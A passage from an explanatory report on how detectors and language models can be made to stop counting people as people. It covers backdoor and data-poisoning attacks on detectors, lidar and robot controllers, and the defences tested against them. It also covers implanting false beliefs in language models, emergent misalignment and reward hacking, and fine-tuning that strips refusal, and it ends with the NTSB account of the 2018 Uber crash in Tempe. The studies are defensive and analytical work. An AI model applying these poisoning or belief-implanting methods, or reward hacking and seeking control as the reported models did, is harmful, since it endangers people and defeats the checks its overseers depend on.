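A trigger's position and size also affect how well it works. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to label everything in an image "person" when a patch appeared in the top left corner. The best success rate with the patch in that corner was 87 per cent, but the average was about 4 per cent when they moved the patch through 144 positions across the image. Resizing the patch also lowered the success rate. Random placement made little difference in *BadDet*, where the trigger was also placed randomly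 in the training images. Triggers seem to work mainly under the conditions that the training data covered. Liu and colleagues therefore trained with a mug as the trigger, photographed from several angles, at several sizes and positions, and report a considerably stronger attack.

Everyday objects can serve as triggers. Earlier experiments used a T-shirt bought from a market. The lack of a large annotated collection had held back realistic tests, so Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) assembled about 11,800 annotated frames with T-shirts and hats as triggers for *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*. The trigger in *CIS-BA* (2025) is a particular arrangement of ordinary objects in the scene, so an inspector looking for a suspicious patch would find nothing.

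The risk of injury can differ from the success rate per image because a moving vehicle photographs the same pedestrian many times. If each image independently had a 67 per cent chance of missing him, the chance of missing him ten times in a row would be about 2 per cent, but it would be close to 67 per cent if the trigger hid him consistently. The actual chance depends on the camera angle, the lighting and how the vehicle combines successive images, and tests on separate images cannot measure these effects. Such experiments also cannot show how often anyone poisons the data of a system in use.

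### Poisoning without a wrong label

An attacker can change what a detector counts as a person without falsifying any labels. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, attacked detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and records a scene as a cloud of points. They added a dense clump of points to a car in 16 of 3,260 training scenes, about 0.5 per cent, and left every label correct. When they added the same clump to pedestrians after training, a detector called PointPillars classified 63 per cent of them as cars and failed to detect the other 37 per cent. It classified 83 per cent of cyclists as cars and failed to detect 15 per cent.

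A pedestrian is in less danger from being relabelled than from going undetected if the machine has a backup rule against hitting any detected object. In the usual form of relabelling, as *ODPure* (2026) defines it, the bounding box stays accurate and only its class changes. The rule would therefore still protect a pedestrian labelled "car", but not one with no box.

It is unclear how much of this effect the backdoor caused. Parsons and Li compared their clump with a ball of random points, using the same training schedule. With the random points, the detector labelled 29 per cent of pedestrians as cars and missed the other 71 per cent, so it failed on every pedestrian, as it had with the clump. The clump's careful design evidently made relabelling more likely. But the comparison did not include a clean detector shown the same clump, a control that Chan and colleagues ran in 2022. Adding 1,000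 points on top of a pedestrian might confuse even an unpoisoned detector.

Ordinary performance also fell after the attack, with average precision without the clump dropping from 63.6 to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute this to the extra round of training, because the random-point version fell further, to 55.9. A developer who compared the scores before and after would notice a drop of that size, but couldn't identify the cause from the scores alone.

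The study's headline figures also count any car detection with a score above 0.1, a low bar. A second detector, SECOND, required 10 per cent poisoning and looser scoring to relabel an average of 47.5 per cent of pedestrians and cyclists. With the threshold at 0.5, this fell to 25.5 per cent. The study is a simulation in which the points exist only in the recordings, and nobody has yet shown that a physical object built to this design would work on a street.

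### Driving models and robot controllers

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti in the scene with a language-based trigger. It reports that, with 2.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack made the model produce the attacker's chosen output 90 per cent of the time on average, with no false activations. The model might still recognise the pedestrian but give bad driving advice, so this result is weaker evidence of a change in what the model counts as a person than a missing bounding box is.

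Robot controllers known as vision-language-action models turn images and a written instruction directly into movements, so they need not produce a list of people that an auditor could check. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), poisoning 1 per cent of the training demonstrations made simulated robots carry out the attacker's chosen task in 75 to 80 per cent of trials on average, while they kept their performance on ordinary tasks.

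Other robot studies use measures that are harder to interpret. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark with 4 per cent poisoning, counts every failure as a success for attacks meant to stop a robot from completing its task. But robots also fail without any attack. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, clean versions of the OpenVLA controller failed 32.3 per cent of tasks on average when the trigger was present, and clean versions of three other controllers failed 6 to 9 per cent.

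*SilentDrift* (2026), which poisoned 2 per cent of its data, corrects for this by dividing the drop in completed tasks by the number the robot completes without the trigger. A robot that completes 67.7 per cent of its tasks with or without the trigger would score 32.3 per cent on the benchmark's measure and zero on the corrected measure.

*State Backdoor* (2026) trained controllers for tasks such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg, using data recorded from a real robot arm, with 10 per cent of it poisoned. All four robot studies measure how well the robot performs its task, which doesn't show whether it avoids people, since a controller could fail every peg insertion and still avoid the technician beside it, or the reverse.

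### Defences tested on detectors

Chan and colleagues also built a defence, Detector Cleanse, which checks each image as the detector processes it. It blends fragments of other objects into every box the detector draws and measures how evenly the detector then spreads probability across the classes. A trigger makes the spread unusually narrow or wide. They tested the defence on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images. For the attack that makes people vanish, they report 88.6 per cent accuracy, 9.0 per cent missed attacks and 2.4 per cent false alarms at the most lenient setting.

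Those three figures add up to 100, which suggests that the error rates are shares of all 1,000 images. If so, the defence missed 18 per cent of the poisoned images and raised an alarm on 4.8 per cent of the clean ones. At that rate, a camera that analyses ten images a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Two older defences, adapted from image classifiers, did worse. One missed at least 30 per cent of attacks when set to reject 5 per cent of clean images. The other judged only 17 of 30 detectors correctly, barely better than chance.

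Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, requires fewer resources. After Chan and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned COCO detectors on clean VOC images, the trigger still made one detector miss 63 per cent of people and the other miss 51 per cent. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the trigger still made them miss more than 40 per cent of the signs.

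Filtering the training data works best when the labels are wrong, because a reviewer can see that a person has no box. It works less well against *Mirage*, whose labels are all correct. Parsons and Li considered a filter for the strong laser reflections that a physical version of their clump would produce, but traffic signs produce them too, so the filter would reject a lot of harmless data. They tested no defences, so they have no measured failure rate to support their pessimism about filters.

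Another approach searches a finished detector for possible triggers. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), one such tool, ODSCAN, fails unless the attack turns one particular class into another. It might therefore be better at detecting a backdoor that turns pedestrians into cars than one that makes any object vanish. A different method looks for disagreement between a detector's modules, but it works only on two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN and assumes that the backdoor is in one module.

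Attackers can also target systems that add a second sensor as a safeguard. Parsons and Li cite BadFusion, which attacked detectors that combine a camera with lidar by putting a trigger only in the camera image. *Physical Backdoor* reports success rates of up to 98.21 per cent for attacks on thermal detectors in digital tests.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes designed to hide the wearer from a detector that uses both visible and thermal images, tested on five volunteers at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The attack needs no poisoning, because the pattern exploits weaknesses the detector already has. When one detector combines both sensors, an attacker has only one model to fool. Two separately trained detectors, with a rule to stop if either finds a person, would probably be harder to defeat but would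 cause more false stops.

### People whom ordinary training covers poorly

A detector can leave people out even if nobody has tampered with it. One possible cause is the labelling rules, which differ between datasets. The detectors in the lidar experiments have separate classes for pedestrians and cyclists, so a rule about "pedestrians" would not cover a cyclist unless the rule's designer added that class. A wheelchair user might go into either class or neither, depending on the annotators' instructions.

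Chan and colleagues discovered the effect of such differences in class definitions by accident. VOC's "tv" class includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After they fine-tuned a model on VOC, the backdoor it had learned from COCO still made it label 38 per cent of cars as "persons", but only 5 per cent of televisions. They attribute the gap to the different meanings of "tv". Anyone who merges two datasets with different rules for "person" could create a similar mismatch without noticing, because both datasets use the same word.

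*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared 33 detection methods and found that 27 missed children more often than adults. The average miss rate for children was 1.3 times the adult rate. The gap was no smaller among the 24 most accurate methods, which all missed children more often, with a ratio of 1.4. The miss rate for women was about 1.1 times that for men.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) repeated the comparison with eight more recent detectors on four datasets. Detectors missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations, and the average gap was 20.14 per cent, apparently in percentage points. Average miss rates were similar for women and men, and for people with darker and lighter skin. Both studies therefore found a gap for children, but the smaller gender gap in the earlier study did not recur. Neither study establishes that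 unbalanced training data caused the gap for children, who are also smaller than adults and so take up fewer pixels at the same distance.

Overall scores can hide this kind of fault too. Suppose a detector misses 40 per cent of children and 20 per cent of adults, and children make up 5 per cent of the people in the test. The overall miss rate is 21 per cent, only one percentage point above the rate for adults. Unlike a backdoor, the fault shows up in ordinary images, so a tester can find it by calculating the miss rate for each group separately. That requires a test set labelled by group. The two studies had such labels for age and gender, but neither reports a miss rate for wheelchair users.

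## Experiments that change what a language model's categories mean

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Unlike an object detector, it usually doesn't list the things it has classed as people. Researchers have to infer its definition of a person from how it defines the word, which individuals it calls people, and how it treats them when it writes code, gives advice or directs a machine. They have tried to change such definitions by editing stored facts, fine-tuning, poisoning training data and adding text to the conversation. Several of these experiments changed either what a model said about a category or how it used the category, but not both.

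### Editing a stored category

Editing methods try to change one thing a trained model has learned and leave the rest alone. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests whether moving something to a new category also gives it that category's properties. If an edit reclassifies cobras as dogs, for example, the model should infer that cobras bark and play fetch. The study uses 976 such edits, written by hand, covering 164 subjects in 41 categories of animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments.

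The researchers applied the edits to Llama-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in three ways: fine-tuning; ROME, which changes parameters directly to overwrite a single fact; and a sentence in the prompt that asked the model to imagine the change. Each edit gave only the subject and its new category, and multiple-choice questions then tested the model on the subject's properties. Nineteen people answered the same kind of questions.

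| | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Correct on properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Correct on properties that should stay the same | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Guessing would score roughly 25 per cent. The unedited model scored lower on properties that should change, presumably because it chose the subject's original property, which was among the options. After fine-tuning, the model nearly always gave the new category but did no better than chance on the changed properties. The prompt did best, but its score was only a little over half the human score.

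A safety rule depends more on the properties a model gives a category's members than on the category's name. Suppose an engineer edits a warehouse model to make it count agency workers as staff. The model might then answer "yes" when asked whether an agency worker is staff, but still plan routes that pass too close to him. This weakness of editing would also limit an attacker who tried to remove people from a class.

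*TAXI* moves one member between categories. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) instead keeps a concept's name and replaces its definition. A tester can then check how the edit affects an instance of the concept, such as Victoria University Press for "publisher".

*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports tests that used ROME to change a concept's definition in a language model. After the change, the model still placed the old instances in the concept. Definitions were also harder to edit than facts, and repeated edits to definitions damaged the model's general abilities faster.

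The wording changed here but the membership stayed the same, which is almost the reverse of the Solarian case. An auditor who asked such a model to define "staff" could get an alarming answer even though the model still sorts people correctly. A model's definition, whether alarming or reassuring, is therefore weak evidence of how it sorts people.

The percentages may not apply to current systems, because Llama-2 7B is an old, small model and a limited search found no later test of category editing. A newer editor, AlphaEdit, also had limited success when editing facts in a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report that it often implanted one aspect or consequence of a false claim but failed to produce a coherent set of beliefs.

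### Training on documents from an invented world

Slocum and colleagues had much more success with synthetic document fine-tuning. For each of 24 false claims, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, and had a language model turn it into articles, textbooks and academic papers. They put a tag in front of each invented document, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tags and web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

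One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model had just memorised the claim, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks where the claim was only indirectly relevant. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Document training and a persuasive prompt both changed its answers on such tasks.

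Prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, but document-trained models usually kept it. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns, and document-trained models often tried to persuade it instead. Longer reasoning before answering also did little to weaken the implanted beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a model designed for such reasoning.

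Document training worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. If the same is true of definitions, asking a model to check a definition is a poor test, because the model could reject the definition and still use it in planning.

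Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated factual claims, not definitions of people or moral beliefs. But by analogy, a small, plausible claim such as "the night cleaners left the company in May" would probably take hold more firmly than "people with foreign accents are not human". The claim about the cleaners could be enough to remove them from a class called "staff".

The researchers also looked for traces inside the model using probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes for truth classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter kind, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from both natural and implanted truths, caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. An inspector with this tool would probably find an absurd alteration but could easily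 miss a plausible one.

### A field that can hold any claim

Document training normally needs a separate run for each claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented claims, placing each claim in that field before the documents about it.

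They then put new claims in the field and counted how often the model acted on a claim without mentioning the field as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent with 100 training claims and 86 per cent with 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the test easier. When challenged, the model also gave up a claim more readily than models trained on that claim alone.

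If this worked for definitions, anyone who could write in the field could redefine the protected class without retraining the model.

When the untrained model went along with a claim, it almost always said that the information came from the prompt, so its low starting rate of 9 per cent doesn't mean that it ignored the claims. Sutradhar and Roger also found, in preliminary experiments, that small models often acted as if they believed facts placed in an ordinary system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. A person whom a prompt wrongly excludes is hardly better off if the model follows the definition without believing it. But the difference matters to an auditor, because a model that cites the prompt as its source leaves evidence in the log.

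Training on a single claim also made models worse at telling real entities from fictional ones, while the model trained on many claims kept most of this ability. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether 24 real and 24 fictional entities were real. They scored each model by taking its average probability of "real" for the real entities and subtracting its average for the fictional ones. A perfect model would score 1, and one that could not tell them apart would score 0. A rule that protects only real targets depends on the same distinction, as in the case, discussed later, of agents that were told their targets were simulated.

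### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this by training on insecure code, and researchers call the result emergent misalignment. A later paper, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

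One possible explanation is that the training changed how the model represents honesty. To test this, the researchers steered the fine-tuned model using a direction that corresponds to honesty in the original model's internal activity. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction, so it still had its original meaning.

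That is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't rule out a smaller change. Both scores were well above the original model's, so a strong push towards honesty may have compensated for some damage. Steering also left 24.2 and 20.8 per cent of answers misaligned in the separate alignment test, which suggests that honesty was only part of what had changed.

The broad effects are also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The damage therefore depends partly on how the model already represents each question. The type of training matters too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained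 on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It also reports refusal separately, since a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without becoming misaligned in other ways. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that even ordinary fine-tuning with no harmful examples can weaken refusal. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so far, and their competing explanations are based on different models and data.

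If misalignment spreads only because a model has learned to classify its own conduct as bad, changing that classification might prevent the spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. This training did not stop reward hacking from causing emergent misalignment. Either the new belief was too shallow, as the title suggests, or the spread does not depend on that belief.

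These studies measure a model's answers and internal directions, not whom it counts as a person. They still give developers a reason to retest how a model handles a protected class after fine-tuning it on an unrelated subject.

### Poisoned documents in the training data

Fine-tuning requires some control over the model, but an outsider may be able to poison its original training data, because developers collect much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents such an attack needs. The collaboration included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

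Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to test a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested.

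Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In this study, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough to poison both. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

This backdoor did not alter a definition. A model that produces gibberish after a trigger can still have an accurate definition of a human being. In other experiments, Souly and colleagues used triggers to make one model switch from English to German and others comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. These changes don't require new definitions either.

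The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many documents it would take to narrow a protected class. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, but that figure is no better a guide, because they were fine-tuning a finished model and wanted the claim to hold without a trigger.

An older attack, which Souly and colleagues cite, comes closer to changing what words mean. In 2023, Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make the model T5 treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. This changes the attitude attached to a word but not what the word refers to. If a group's name became negative in this way, a system that screened messages for hostility might misjudge the group while still identifying its members correctly.

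Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training data survive the later safety training that commercial models receive, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

### Familiar words in an unfamiliar order

Text in a conversation can reorganise a model's representations without changing any of its parameters. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long sequence by moving repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only this sequence. To predict the next word, the model had to infer which words were neighbours on the grid.

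The researchers used a quantity called Dirichlet energy to measure whether the model's internal activity matched the grid:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average internal activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar representations. Suppose three words, A, B and C, are in a row, and a single number represents each. Values of 0, 1 and 2 give an energy of 4, because the formula counts each neighbouring pair twice. Values of 0, 2 and 1 put A and B further apart and give an energy of 10.

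The energy fell as the sequence grew longer. Shortly after the energy reached its minimum, the model's accuracy at predicting a valid next word began to rise rapidly. Simple copying of earlier word pairs did not explain the improvement. In another test, which arranged the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer of the network but almost opposite each other in a later one, matching their positions on the ring.

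The result was different for words with a strong existing order. Park and colleagues placed the days of the week around a ring in shuffled order and looked at the directions in which the model's representations of the days varied most. The first two directions still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the shuffled order appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still predicted the shuffled order well when given enough text.

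The model's predictions followed the new order of the days, but an auditor who looked only at the strongest pattern would conclude that the days had kept their usual meaning. "Person" is also closely tied to many other words, so a conversation might change how a model uses it while leaving most of its usual representation in place. The experiment doesn't establish that this happens, because its task was about which word could follow another, not what the words refer to.

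People have also got past models' refusals by redefining terms within a conversation.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still represent them as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the standard markers that follow it.

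At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted mostly resembled other harmful requests. By the end of the markers, they resembled requests the model accepted. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at first and refused requests later. This suggests that the models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it.

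Zhao and colleagues turned the earlier comparison into a score. If h is the internal activity at the end of an instruction, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages for known harmful and harmless instructions, the score in each layer is

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀),

where cos measures how closely two patterns point in the same direction. They averaged s over all layers. A positive result means that the request looks more like a harmful one to the model.

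The researchers also intervened on the model's activity, because similar patterns could arise without affecting its judgement. They asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". Pushing the model's activity in the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction therefore made the model more likely to decline without making it judge the request harmful.

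The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. Their definition of a harmful request stayed intact, but they no longer followed the rule to refuse such requests. Correcting the definition would not help, but an independent check based on the model's own harmfulness score might.

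Other failures do involve the judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues used their score to classify requests that the models had accepted. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the score correctly identified.

| Model | Plain harmful requests that the model accepted | Successful persuasive rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat 7B | 93.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama3-instruct 8B | 59.3% | 65.0% |
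| Qwen2-instruct 7B | 54.6% | 75.0% |

For two of the three models, more than 40 per cent of the plain requests scored as harmless. Those models may have had too narrow a category of harm, or, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the cut-off of zero may have been in the wrong place. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in five model families, but also that some rewordings lowered the harmfulness signal itself. An investigator therefore cannot tell from a loss of refusal alone whether the concept of harm has changed.

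A model could have an intact concept of harm but a faulty concept of a person. For example, it could represent "run over a worker" as extremely harmful and still classify a particular worker as equipment. Tests that vary the request but not who would be harmed would miss this fault.

### Changing "human" itself

The most direct experiment would keep a rule such as "do not harm people" unchanged, change only whom the model counts as a person, and measure who gets hurt. A limited search of research papers found no test of this kind from 2026.

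*AGENTSAFE* (2025) is a safety benchmark for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. It counts an instruction as unsafe if the agent's plan contains an action likely to harm an entity by more than a threshold set for that entity. It then sorts threats into categories modelled on Asimov's laws, according to whether the entity is a human, another object or the agent itself. The benchmark fixes in advance which entities are human, so it can test whether an agent will carry out a harmful instruction, but not what happens after the agent's definition of a human changes.

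Researchers could use existing methods to make the missing change. For example, they could use synthetic documents to train a model to treat workers in orange suits at a simulated site as mannequins, and then have it direct a machine there. The site would also need some workers in ordinary clothes, whom the model would still classify as people. If injuries rose only among the workers in orange, the new definition would be the likely cause. If injuries rose equally in both groups, the training would more likely have weakened the rule against harming people or the model's ability to follow it.

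## Accident investigations of machines that failed to recognise a person

The experiments described so far used recorded images, simulators and text, so no one was hurt when a system missed a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her in several ways, but never as a pedestrian.

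Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from data that Uber supplied. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The distances are rough estimates added for this report. They assume a constant 43.5 mph (19.4 metres per second), close to the car's average speed over those seconds.

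| Seconds before impact | Estimated distance | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 109 m | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 101 m | Other | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 53 m | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
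| 2.6 | 51 m | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 49 m | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 29 m | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 23 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB gives distances for two earlier moments, 350 feet (107 metres) at 5.6 seconds before impact and 243 feet (74 metres) at 3.9 seconds. Both are within about 2 metres of the estimates.

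### From a class to a predicted path

The software sorted each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It then used the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal based on its class to predict where it would go. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classed as "other" got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

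Whenever the software changed the woman's class, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. With no earlier positions to compare, it usually predicted that she would stay still. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, as it did 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel up the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction placed her outside the car's path, although she was walking into it.

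The wrong class put the woman in danger because Uber's software expected her to move like a member of that class. It did not remove her from protection in the way a foreign accent did on Solaria, because the software had no rule that allowed it to hit a bicycle or another car. The software applied the properties of each class, which were wrong for a woman on foot, whereas the language model that called cobras dogs often gave them no doglike properties.

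It is less clear whether the software could have classed her as a pedestrian at that spot. According to the final report and the NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system never did so because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. If so, its definition of a pedestrian depended partly on location.

In its analysis, the NTSB writes that the system could identify pedestrians and that its only limitation was that it could not assign them the goal of crossing the road. The agency's description of the design also suggests that the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, because if it kept classifying someone there as a pedestrian, it might still predict from their speed that they would cross. The software therefore probably both failed to recognise this woman as a pedestrian, perhaps because of the bicycle, and did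 not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

### How much room the car had

These calculations are also rough estimates, and the NTSB did not make them. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Uber limited its system's braking to 7 m/s², so at 19.4 m/s the car needed about 27 metres (19.4² ÷ 14). It had about 109 metres left to stop when it first detected the woman, and 23 metres when it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact.

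The actual limit was stricter, because Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. At that rate the system would take 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, which raises the stopping distance to about 40 metres. The car was that far from the point of impact about 2.1 seconds before the collision, when the software classified the woman as a bicycle travelling up the next lane.

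If an emergency called for harder braking than the limits allowed, the system suppressed braking for one second. During that second it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms might make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator got no alert when the second began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

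Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because another rule kept the system from braking hard to soften a crash that the permitted braking could not prevent. In such cases, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. With 23 metres left, the crash was already unavoidable within Uber's braking limits, so without the delay the system would only have sounded its alert a second earlier.

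If the system had instead braked as hard as both limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit the woman at about 34 mph. If it could have braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at about 16 mph. Tempe police found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres. Full braking at 1.2 seconds could therefore, in principle, have stopped the car about 2 metres short of her, but that margin leaves almost no time for the brakes to respond.

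### The causes the NTSB named

The NTSB decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked up about a second before the impact. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid her.

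The agency also named three failings at Uber as contributing causes: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of the operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, for instance, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The other contributing causes were Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

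The NTSB included the classification fault in its findings but not in this list, and described it as a software limitation whose risk Uber did not manage adequately. The agency reasoned that a system still in development is bound to make mistakes, so a company that tests one on public roads needs other safeguards. It therefore ranked the misclassification below the missing safeguards, although the misclassification was an essential step in the sequence that led to the woman's death.

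Uber had good reason to expect people to cross the road away from crosswalks, but it did not design its software to account for them. Its vehicle operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for them.

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving. The two companies were concerned that their radars would interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, then ran a physical test with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.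 The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Volvo's system also relied on classes, since it was designed to detect pedestrians, cyclists, large animals and vehicles. A second system with its own definition of a pedestrian can therefore make up for an error in the first, unless it makes the same one.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

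Two of the software changes dealt with classification. The system could now assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk. It also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. The second change is more general because it helps the software predict the path of anyone it misclassifies, including people its designers never considered.

Other changes made the car safer once it had recognised an emergency. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the system brake to soften a crash it could not prevent. It also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³, which by the same rough estimate would cut the stopping distance at the Tempe speed from 40 metres to about 30. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and then kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was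 testing at up to 25 mph, down from a maximum of 45 mph before the crash.

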